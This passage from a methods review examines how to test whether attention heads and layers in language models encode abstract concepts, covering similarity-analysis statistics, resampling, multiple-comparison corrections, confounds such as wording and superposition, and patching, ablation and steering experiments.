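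The study also shows how the choice of effect size formula can change a conclusion. Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation. The reported values of about 1.9 match the result of dividing by the standard deviation of all 84 distances combined. That standard deviation grows with the difference between the means, so with 28 distances in one group and 56 in the other, d can't exceed about 2.1. The more common formula pools the standard deviations within the two groups and gives 4.1 to 4.4.

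When Vasilenko cut the documents to their first 512 tokens, he got values of 3.1 to 4.0 and concluded that the effect had grown. Those values are above 2.1, so they must come from a different formula. If he used the pooled version, the effect shrank. The average distances at layer 8 support a decrease, since the gap fell from 0.0154 for full documents to 0.0107 for shortened ones.

### Resampling the stimuli

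The bootstrap estimates how much a score would change if the researcher had chosen different prompts, which a permutation test doesn't show. It treats the existing prompts as a stand-in for all the prompts the researcher could have written. The researcher draws 1,050 prompts at random from a set of 1,050, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then rebuilds both matrices, computes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error of the original score.

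Schütt and colleagues leave out pairs that join a prompt to its own copy. Including them would raise every score, because a prompt is always identical to itself and every design matrix predicts this. In a set of n prompts, on average one pair in n is of this kind. With 20 prompts from two equally common concepts, including these pairs would give a head with no information about the concept an average score of about 0.09. With 1,050 prompts, the effect is negligible.

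Bonner and Epstein avoided duplicates by drawing 90% of their images without replacement. But these samples overlap so much that the scores vary too little. The standard deviation of a simple average across such samples is only a third of its true standard error, and the same should be roughly true of a correlation between matrices. Bonner and Epstein mention no correction for this, so their standard errors are probably about three times too small.

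In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, the bootstrap accurately estimated the variation between sets of stimuli with at least 40 stimuli, and overestimated it with fewer. They prefer to compute p-values with a t-test that uses the bootstrap standard error. Reading the p-value directly from the spread of resampled scores requires many more bootstrap samples and, in small studies, ignores the uncertainty about the spread itself.

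The bootstrap can also test whether a unit fits one hypothesis better than another, for example that it encodes a word's role rather than the word itself. The researcher computes both scores on each resampled set of prompts and looks at how much their difference varies. Label shuffling is unsuitable for this, as Nili and colleagues explain, because it simulates a unit related to neither hypothesis rather than one that fits both equally well.

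Comparing a design matrix with a rival is often more informative than testing its score against zero. According to Schütt and colleagues, correlations between RDMs tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in all of them. In language models, prompts that share many words could have the same effect. A significant score may therefore show only that the unit carries some information about the prompts, and a rival design matrix can help identify what kind.

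### What takes the place of subjects

Brain studies also have to account for differences between people. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that fit brain activity equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then used only a small sample of those stimuli in each experiment. Tests that accounted for differences between people but not between stimuli found a false difference in up to 60% of experiments. Adding people increased the error rate because it made the results more precise only for the stimuli in the sample.

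Resampling people and stimuli together seems the natural solution, but it overestimates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three bootstrap variances:

corrected variance = 2(V_people + V_stimuli) − V_both

Suppose differences between people contribute 1 to the variance, differences between stimuli contribute 4, and noise, including any interaction between person and stimulus, contributes 2. The true total is 7. Bootstrapping people alone gives 1 + 2 = 3, and bootstrapping stimuli alone gives 4 + 2 = 6. Bootstrapping both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. This formula is accurate for large samples, but small samples need additional factors.

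In a language model study, what to resample in place of people depends on the claim. If the claim concerns one head in Llama 3.1 70B, the model isn't a sample from a larger population, and only the items need resampling. If the study covers every possible item, even the items don't need resampling, because there are no others to generalise to. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that covers all five fingers, and the same would apply to a study of the seven days of the week.

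A claim that a head represents a concept in any wording requires a test that treats templates as a second factor. Three templates are too few to estimate how much the result varies between them. The corrected bootstrap was accurate in the simulations with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. With only a few templates, it is better to report each template's score.

Random seeds can serve as replicates when the model generates text. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had five models list animals and looked for activations that predict a switch between categories, such as from farm animals to sea animals. Each of their 100 seeds produced a different list. The variation between seeds shows how much the results differ across lists generated from one instruction, but not whether they would hold for another instruction.

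The signal might also depend on particular animals rather than on the act of switching. To reduce this risk, Leckie and colleagues put each category entirely in either the training or the test data. In Gemma 2 9B, classifiers still distinguished switches from continuations, with an AUC of up to 0.87 at the switch and 0.72 just before it. Both figures come from the best layer, so they are probably slightly too high.

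Using whole models as subjects supports broader claims, but the heads of one model have no fixed counterparts in another, so a researcher can compare only summaries, such as each model's highest concept score or the depth of its best layer. Models from the same family may also share training data and design choices. In Pinier and colleagues' study, the correlation between brain scores and concept scores differed by model family, so their 17 models provide fewer than 17 independent results.

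### Noise ceilings

In brain research, even a true hypothesis can't reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise and people differ. The correlation it would reach is called the noise ceiling. Bonner and Epstein estimated a ceiling of 0.30 for a brain region that responds to scenes. Several layers of their network reached that value, so a correlation that looks modest was as high as the data allowed.

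Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average RDM across everyone, which overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average, which underestimates the ceiling because the average comes from limited data.

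A language model's activations contain no recording noise, so calculating a noise ceiling requires another source of variation, such as templates. A researcher can average the activations for each concept within each template and compute one RDM of the concepts per template. If every pair of these RDMs correlates at 0.25 solely because of one shared pattern, a matrix containing only that pattern would correlate with each RDM at 0.5. With four templates, the expected lower and upper bounds on the ceiling are 0.35 and 0.66, so the ceiling remains uncertain. With 16 templates, the bounds narrow to 0.46 and 0.54.

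The noise ceiling is separate from the maximum concept score, which depends only on ties in the design matrix. A head could score low relative to that maximum because its geometry changes from template to template, or because its geometry is stable but the design matrix doesn't describe it. Comparing the score with the noise ceiling helps distinguish these cases.

### Testing thousands of units

If none of the 5,120 attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B encoded the concept and a researcher tested each at the 0.05 level, about 256 would be significant by chance. There are three common ways to deal with this.

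The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 5,120 heads, each p-value has to be below about 0.00001, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Bonner and Epstein used it across the layers of their network. For thousands of heads it requires a lot of computation, because a permutation test needs at least 102,399 shuffles to produce such a small p-value. It can also be too strict when heads behave alike.

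Controlling the false discovery rate permits some false positives but limits their expected share of the selected heads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/5,120. It then selects every head up to the largest k whose p-value is at or below that threshold. If 100 heads are selected, the threshold is about 0.001, a hundred times the Bonferroni threshold. Nili and colleagues use false discovery control when they search a whole brain volume, and Leckie and colleagues use it across layers. But with only 5,000 shuffles, at least 21 heads must reach the smallest possible p-value before any can be selected, so the procedure would miss a concept that only one head encodes.

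The third method uses the maximum statistic. In each of 1,000 shuffles, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 5,120 heads and records only the highest score. A head is significant if its real score is higher than 95% of these maxima. Using the same labels for every head preserves the correlations between heads' scores. If all 5,120 were copies of one head, the threshold would be the same as for a single test, whereas Bonferroni would still divide the significance level by 5,120.

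| Method | What it keeps below 5% | Fewest shuffles that could detect a single real head |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | 102,399 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives among selected heads | 102,399 |
| Maximum statistic | Chance of any false positive | 19 |

Nineteen shuffles would give a very unstable threshold, so 1,000 or more are preferable. Chance scores vary more in some heads than in others, and those heads could supply most of the maxima, which would make real effects in the other heads harder to detect. Dividing each head's scores by the standard deviation of its own shuffled scores reduces this problem.

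Any other choice the researcher makes after seeing the results adds to the number of tests. Trying three token positions and two distance measures for every head gives 30,720 scores instead of 5,120. The maximum statistic can account for all of them if the researcher takes the highest score over every combination in each shuffle.

### Selecting and measuring on the same prompts

The highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to fall on new prompts, even if the researcher has corrected for the number of tests. Suppose a researcher uses 40 prompts from two equally common concepts to rank 5,120 heads. Each head has two equally common outputs that are unrelated to the concept. The best head would typically score about 0.34, but its expected score on new prompts would be about 0.

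Using the same data to select units and to measure their effect is called circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about it in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of neurons recorded before and after a manipulation that has no overall effect. If researchers group the neurons by their initial activity, those that started low seem to become more active. Some were low only by chance, so their next measurements tend to be closer to the average.

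The selection can also be informal. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study in which researchers chose the time windows after inspecting the recorded waves. It adds that researchers may alternate between looking at data and analysing them for months, until they no longer remember which came first. Choosing a layer after looking at a plot of separation across layers is the same kind of informal selection.

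The simplest protection is to divide the stimuli into two halves, with all wordings of an item in the same half. The researcher uses the first half to choose the token position, the distance measure and the units, and the second half only to measure the chosen units. If the first half yields five heads, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold in the second half is 0.01 instead of 0.00001. Swapping the halves and repeating the selection shows whether the same heads rank highest. The ranking is less reliable with this method because each half contains fewer prompts.

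Bonner and Epstein did part of their analysis on new data. They chose 50 units from one layer of their network by how well each unit's RDM matched both an RDM describing walkable paths and an RDM from the brain region. They didn't test the units individually. On the original images, the 50 units together matched both RDMs about as well as the whole layer did, but this comparison is circular because they had used the same images to choose the units.

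They then used the 50 units to classify 100 outdoor landscapes as easy or hard to move through, and were right 90% of the time. Only one of 5,000 randomly chosen sets of 50 units from the same layer did better. For 13 other landscape properties, the selected units never ranked above the 69th percentile of random sets. This is good evidence that the selected units, as a group, carry information specific to navigation, even though some of them may have been selected by chance.

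Studies of language models, including those by Opiełka, Pinier, AlKhamissi and their colleagues, often rank units without testing whether each one exceeds chance. Ranking is a reasonable way to choose candidates for further experiments, but some units will rank highest even if none encodes the concept. Among the 131,072 entries of AlKhamissi and colleagues' Llama model, noise alone would give the top 0.125% t values above about 3.

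The top score for "previous" and "next" in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* is only 0.16, but it is probably well above chance. With 300 independent prompts, the best of 5,120 uninformative two-output heads would typically score less than 0.05. The prompts probably aren't fully independent, because familiar lists such as the days of the week contain few distinct items. A permutation test that keeps related prompts together would therefore still be worthwhile.

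## When similarity structure misstates what is encoded

A unit can match a concept's design matrix far better than chance for reasons unrelated to the concept, or match it poorly despite encoding the concept perfectly. A permutation test can rule out chance, but it can't detect either problem.

### Similarity inherited from the prompts

Similar texts tend to produce similar activations even in a network with random weights, because nearly identical inputs to a layer usually give nearly identical outputs. If the prompts for one concept share more words with one another than with other prompts, part of the concept score will come from the wording.

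For example, the similarities among a unit's activations might correlate at 0.9 with the similarities among the prompts' words. Those word similarities might correlate at 0.3 with the design matrix, because most prompts about opposites contain adjectives. Even if the rest of the unit's activity is unrelated to the concept, its concept score will be about 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. With many prompts, hardly any shuffle of the labels will reach 0.27, so the result will be statistically significant.

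Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be when comparing two networks. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of ResNet-18, a pretrained image classifier. They compared the networks' first layers on 20 pictures using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that centres two similarity matrices and takes the cosine between them. The two random networks scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar pictures.

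To correct for this, Cui and colleagues computed a similarity matrix K₀ from the raw pictures and subtracted a multiple of it from each network's matrix K:

corrected K = K − αK₀

α is the value that makes the remaining entries as small as possible, as in an ordinary regression. After this correction, the score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained networks scored higher, as expected. The random networks' score of 0.43 may come from their shared architecture, or from effects of the input that a linear correction can't remove.

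The same correction helped RSA, but only in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on small pictures with one trained on a larger collection, and counted how many of the 50 pairs were more similar than pairs of random networks. In the second of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA identified either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how they made the random networks, while corrected RSA identified all of them. From the fourth block on, neither version identified any. Subtracting the previous layer's matrix instead of the input's helped in deeper blocks, but it also removes everything the earlier layers computed.

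Their one test on text used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, which they trained further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected the model to change less when the training language was more similar to English. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. These figures come from only four languages, although the researchers repeated the training ten times.

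In a search for concepts, two controls can show how much of a score the wording explains. The first is to compute a concept score from the average of each prompt's token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer. The embedding of the last token alone won't work if all prompts end in the same token. The second is to run the prompts through an untrained copy of the model and score the same unit there. Even complex-looking results can appear in such a copy. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a linear probe could identify a simple input feature from a late layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

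Subtracting input similarity can also remove the concept itself. The words "wonderful" and "awful" express sentiment, so their embeddings may already separate positive from negative sentences. A layer that passes this information on does carry the concept, even though the layer didn't compute it. The uncorrected score is therefore better evidence of whether the information is present, while the corrected score is better for testing whether the model has added to it.

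### An attribute that mimics the concept

Two systems can have nearly the same similarity matrix while responding to different properties of the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their simplest example, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them in one system and on the angle between them in the other. With clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems agree, because the clusters are far apart (9.9 units) and lie in different directions (a cosine of 0.25). With clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance is still 9.9 but the cosine is 1, so the systems disagree. A researcher who used only the first set of points would conclude that the systems work alike.

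The effect also occurs in trained networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained one image classifier on pictures from ten categories, such as airplanes and dogs. They trained another on the same pictures with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. The second network classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was present but was near chance without it, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on the pixel.

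The researchers had chosen the positions so that categories the first network represented as similar had pixels close together. When the test pictures contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's geometry or when the test pictures had no pixel.

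Natural categories can create the same pattern as these deliberately chosen pixel positions. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an airplane, so networks that use different properties could still produce similar matrices. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand according to a simple hierarchy, with animate categories near one another and faces near other faces. A network that relied on these pixels matched human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly worse when the pixel positions were random.

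Dujmović and colleagues consider it sound to use RSA to compare activations with a matrix built from an explicit hypothesis. A concept score is a comparison of this kind, and it lets the researcher write down rival hypotheses and test them too. But a matrix of ones and zeros is easier to match than the geometry of another network. The pixels had to reproduce the distances between all ten categories to match the first network, whereas they could match a binary design matrix just by being in the same place for pictures of the same category and in different places otherwise. Even a random position for each category would probably give a high score.

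Testing on new stimuli doesn't help if they have the same confound. A crossed design removes the confounds the researcher knows about, but Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that completely eliminates the unknown ones. The best response to a suspected confound is to write stimuli in which it no longer predicts the concept, as in the test pictures without the pixel. For example, "dance" and "walk" can each be a noun or a verb, so prompts about plurals and prompts about past tenses could use the same input words. If a head's score drops sharply on these prompts, the original score probably depended on vocabulary.

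### Features that take up more of the activation

A concept can also have a low score because other features account for more of the variation in the activations, as we saw with a few dominant dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues found that training itself creates such imbalances, even between features that a network computes equally well.

They first trained a small MLP with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new data. Nevertheless, the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. On a plot of the first two principal components, the stimuli formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

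Learning order explains part of this difference. Training the network on the hard feature first made the difference smaller, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, whose intermediate steps leave different traces. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted every trace of its four inputs, the difference disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.

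These imbalances can make RSA misleading. Lampinen and colleagues trained many networks on different pairs of features and compared their similarity matrices. Two networks that computed the same two hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The result was much the same with Euclidean and cosine distances.

Stronger features can lower a concept's score. Suppose every feature is either present or absent, and each moves the activation forwards or backwards along its own perpendicular direction. If one or more features are equally strong and the concept is weaker, the concept affects which of two pairs of prompts is more similar only when the prompts within each pair match on the same number of strong features. In a large balanced design, R for the concept equals the probability of such a tie, which is 0.50 with one strong feature, 0.25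 with five and 0.18 with ten. A linear probe could still identify the concept without error in all three cases.

A feature can account for little of the variance in a network's activations and still be important to the network. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without the hard feature, and added a multiple of it to the network's activations. They could then reverse the network's answer about the hard feature on every test item without changing its answers about the easy feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change in activations than reversing the answer about the easy one.

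The researchers found similar imbalances in transformers trained on English sentences generated from a grammar, with questions about each sentence's structure and content. Just before the output, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there were many possible nouns and only two possible numbers. If large language models behave similarly, the word a model is about to produce could hide the relation the prompt asks about. This could also have contributed to the low scores for "previous" and "next" in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*.

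The simpler feature doesn't always dominate. Ordinary convolutional networks represented an object's colour more strongly than its shape. ResNets also learned colour first, but they represented shape more strongly. In the encoders of some transformers, which read the input, sentence structure explained the most variance. A researcher therefore can't correct a score with a fixed adjustment for a feature's difficulty.

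Comparing different units' scores for one concept is safer than comparing one unit's scores for different concepts. If the stronger feature is known, the researcher can score only pairs of prompts that have the same value for it. In the calculation above, this would raise R from 0.50 to 1 when there is one strong feature. If the strong features are unknown, a probe tested on new items can show whether a unit carries information about the concept despite a low score.

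### Equivalent codes with different similarity matrices

Two units can carry the same information in equally usable form and still have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, using four artificial neurons that encode a position on a circle. We can think of the circle as the year, with winter at 0 degrees, spring at 90, summer at 180 and autumn at 270.

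The neurons' preferred positions are also 90 degrees apart. Each neuron outputs the cosine of the angle between its preferred position and the stimulus, or 0 if that cosine is negative. The only free choice is how far to rotate all four preferred positions together.

If the preferred positions coincide with the seasons, each season activates only one neuron, and the similarity between any two seasons is 0. If we rotate the preferred positions by 45 degrees, each season activates two neurons, each at 0.71. Neighbouring seasons now share one active neuron and have a similarity of 0.5, while the similarity between opposite seasons is still 0.

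Both arrangements preserve the position, because subtracting the outputs of opposite neurons gives two coordinates that identify any point on the circle. A later layer needs only different weights to read these coordinates from each arrangement. But a design matrix that predicts higher similarity for neighbouring seasons fits the second arrangement perfectly, while for the first the correlation is undefined because all six similarities are equal. Rotating the first arrangement's neurons by one degree would give neighbours a similarity of 0.017, which is enough for a perfect rank correlation, but even a slight influence from another attribute could hide this difference.

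Rotating activations leaves a similarity matrix unchanged, but turning the neurons' preferred positions changes it because the neurons replace negative values with 0. Turning the positions changes which values become 0, and no rotation of the four outputs can reproduce that change. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the matrix stays the same for all stimuli only if the two codes differ by a rotation or reflection. They also report that training can make such codes drift, changing the similarity matrix even though the codes remain functionally equivalent, and that this happens in networks trained on images.

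This matters for language only when the stimuli have a symmetry that later processing preserves. Naming the next season works the same way for all four seasons, but deciding whether it is likely to snow does not, so the two codes may no longer be interchangeable for that task. The problem is also more relevant to neurons and learned features than to the output of an attention head, which has no cut-off at 0 of its own.

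With eight evenly spaced points on the circle instead of four, neighbouring points have a similarity of 0.71 even in the first arrangement, so their order becomes visible. For the same reason, all twelve months would be a better test than four seasons.

### Many features in few dimensions

A vector with 100 entries allows only 100 perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than 100 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time, but it changes the similarities between activations.

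Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write an activation as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the features and each column of A is one feature's direction. The dot product of two activations is then

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ, with G = AᵀA

If all directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, G is the identity matrix, and the similarity depends only on the features that two stimuli share. If some directions are not perpendicular, pairs of different features also contribute. For example, three features might have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A prompt that activates only the first feature and a prompt that activates only the third share no features, but their cosine similarity is 0.71.

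Liu and colleagues calculated how far the RSA score falls when two networks encode identical features in unrelated random directions. With n features and m dimensions, the expected score is approximately m/(m + n). For 1,000 features, that is about 0.33 with 500 dimensions and 0.09 with 100. Two networks with identical features can score lower than two that share only some features, if the first pair has fewer dimensions. Networks with similar training may arrange their features in related ways, which would make the drop smaller.

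In a search within one model, superposition adds interference to every similarity because feature directions overlap. Suppose each prompt activates ten features of unit strength with random directions in an m-dimensional space. Sharing one feature adds 1 to the dot product of two prompts, while overlaps between the other features add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 10/√m. In Llama 3.1 70B, that standard deviation is 0.88 for an attention head, which produces 128 numbers before its output projection, and 0.11 for the residual stream, which has 8,192. Superposition could therefore obscure a concept much more in a single head than in a whole layer, although the features in a trained model are unlikely to have random directions.

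A possible solution is to compute similarities from learned features instead of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few active features out of a large set. If it recovers the true features, the overlaps no longer affect the similarities.

In toy networks, this recovery often works. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair arranged their shared features differently, so matching their neurons gave low scores. Matching SAE features instead gave much higher scores with 16 or 32 neurons but lower scores with 8, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common. However, Longon and colleagues measured agreement between individual neurons, which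 depends on the choice of axes. RSA already ignores rotations, so it may gain less from SAE features.

Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement in pairs of pretrained vision networks. In most cases, SAE features from one network predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because they trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct the other network's activations, and that training alone should produce some improvement. They also measured the improvement with linear regression, not RSA.

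SAE features can introduce their own errors. An SAE might learn one feature for opposites in English and another for opposites in French. An English prompt and a French prompt about opposites would then share no active feature, and the concept score would miss an abstract direction that exists in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that SAEs minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours high-variance features. SAEs may therefore omit the weak features that RSA is already likely to miss. It is best to compute the concept score from both activations and SAE features, and to investigate any unit for which the two scores disagree.

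### False positives and false negatives

| Source of error | Usual effect on a concept score | Systems in the experiments | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording within a concept | False positive | Image networks and one multilingual language model | Score the token embeddings and an untrained copy |
| An attribute that mimics the concept | False positive | Image networks, compared with one another and with visual cortex | Write prompts that separate the attribute from the concept |
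| Stronger representation of other features | False negative | Small MLPs and transformers, image networks | Hold the stronger feature constant, or train a probe |
| Symmetric stimuli | False negative in some units but not in equivalent ones | A four-neuron model and image networks | Use more values of the symmetric variable |
| Many features in few dimensions | Mostly false negative | Simulations, toy networks and vision networks | Repeat the analysis with SAE features |

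Wording and overlapping feature directions can each raise or lower the RSA score. Wording lowers it when prompts for different concepts share most of their words, as minimal pairs do. Overlapping directions can raise it if features that are common in one category happen to point the same way.

None of these experiments measured a concept score in a large language model, so the size of each error in such models is an open question, although the mathematical results apply to any network that meets their assumptions. Mimicking attributes are probably the most serious problem for a search across thousands of heads, because the search selects the highest scores, and a head that responds to a confound can score as high as one that responds to the concept. Errors that lower scores mainly cause the search to miss heads, so the list of high-scoring heads may be incomplete even if every head on it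 encodes the concept.

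## Whether the located units affect what the model does

A concept score can't show whether later layers use the information a head carries. To find out, researchers change activations while the model runs and measure the effect on its output.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Three kinds of intervention are common, and each answers a different question.

| Intervention | Starting point | Change | Question |
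|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | A prompt on which the model fails | Insert an activation from prompts that work | Can this unit's output restore the answer? |
| Ablation | A prompt on which the model succeeds | Remove the unit's output | Does the model need this unit? |
| Steering | Any prompt | Add a vector to the residual stream | Can this direction change the answer? |

To measure patching effects, Opiełka and colleagues pair a clean prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", with a corrupted one, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". The corrupted prompt no longer demonstrates a relation, so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". They run the corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average output over the clean prompts, and compute

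effect = P(answer with the replacement) − P(answer without it)

The average over all prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect. The heads with the largest average effects form the function vector.

Ablating a unit requires choosing a replacement for its output. Zero is the simplest option, but a unit's output may never be near zero in normal use, so zeroing it can give later layers an input unlike any they had in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead uses the head's average output across the paper's tasks.

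*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these options on a single scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. The original value (3) is a dose of +1, the midpoint (2) is a dose of 0, and the value for the false statement (1) is a dose of −1, so an activation of 0 is a dose of −2. Setting the neuron to zero therefore produces a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement does, instead of only removing the information about truth.

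Steering has a similar problem. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, which makes them much larger than the same heads' normal contribution. A successful result shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they rely on it in ordinary use.

Patching and ablation can also disagree about the same head. Suppose a model answers correctly only when heads A and B both carry the relation. Neither does in a corrupted prompt, so patching one of them changes nothing, but ablating one on a clean prompt makes the model fail. If either head is enough by itself, patching one restores the answer, and ablating one has no effect because the other still carries the relation.

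### How far the two rankings overlap

In all four of Opiełka and colleagues' models, the five heads with the highest concept scores don't overlap with the five with the largest patching effects. The two criteria therefore don't select the same heads, but this isn't evidence that the lists overlap less than chance would predict, since two random lists of five would also share no heads in any of the four models about 94% of the time.

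Longer lists are more informative. Two random lists of K heads from a model with N heads share K²/N heads on average, because each head in one list has a K/N chance of being in the other. The table gives the observed overlap, with the overlap expected by chance in brackets.

| Model | Heads | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
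| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

Opiełka and colleagues test these overlaps with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Imagine painting the top K concept heads red and then drawing K heads at random from the whole model. The probability of drawing exactly t red heads is

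P(t) = C(K, t) × C(N − K, K − t) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The numerator counts the lists that contain t red heads and K − t others, and the denominator counts all possible lists. The p-value is the sum of P(t) over the observed overlap and every larger one. For the 28 shared heads in Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 3 in 100 million. For the 6 in Llama 3.1 70B, it is about 0.01.

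The overlaps at K = 100 are statistically significant in all four models, but some of the excess over chance may arise because both kinds of head occur in similar layers. The test doesn't account for this, since it assumes that every head is equally likely to appear in a list. If both lists in Llama 3.1 8B came at random from the same half of the layers, we would expect 19.5 shared heads, and an overlap of 28 would have a p-value of roughly 0.01.

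Patching effects are also close to zero for most heads, so the ranking far down the list may depend on tiny differences. The overlap at K = 100 therefore mostly involves heads that have little effect when patched individually.

### Patching from one format into another

The standard patching procedure takes activations from one prompt format and inserts them into a corrupted prompt in the same format. This could favour heads that encode the format, which would explain why patching misses the concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by patching between formats in Llama 3.1 70B, for example by inserting activations from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended ones.

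| From | Into | Largest effect of any head | Function-vector heads in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 |

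None of the top five concept heads appeared in any of the six rankings. The two rankings for multiple-choice targets are weak evidence, because no head in them had an effect above 0.02. The other four are stronger evidence that patching within a single format doesn't explain the concept heads' absence.

The effect of 0.23 from multiple-choice into open-ended English is surprising, because function vectors from these two formats are nearly orthogonal. The two formats may share a small component that is enough to restore the task. Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, so it could be close to zero even if the part that later layers use were similar. Alternatively, later layers may respond to both directions in the same way.

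These experiments patch one head at a time. If the model needs several concept heads together, as in the example of heads A and B, patching any one of them would have no effect. Patching the top concept heads at the same time would test this.

### Steering an ambiguous prompt

For their steering experiments, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Three solved examples show one relation, such as antonyms, and two show translation from English to French. When the model is then given a new word without intervention, it usually translates it. Steering is meant to make it apply the other relation instead.

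For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
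| Multiple-choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts raised the probability of "su" and "dou", which begin the French words "sucré" and "doux" (both mean "sweet"). The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the bracket that precedes the answer letter in those prompts. Function vectors therefore encode the form of the answer as well as the relation. The concept vectors had much the same effect whichever prompts they came from.

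The same pattern appeared more widely. Function vectors usually had larger effects when their source matched the format of the ambiguous prompt, and often lost much of this effect otherwise. Opiełka and colleagues also compared the model's full next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats. In all four models, the source format affected these probabilities less for concept vectors than for function vectors.

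A further experiment tested whether the antonym concept vector is specific to English. The ambiguous prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, although the effects were smaller than in the original experiment. The vector seems to strengthen the antonym task while the prompt determines the language.

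This may be why concept vectors have so little effect when the prompt contains no examples. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, function vectors produced the right answer in this zero-shot setting 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains.

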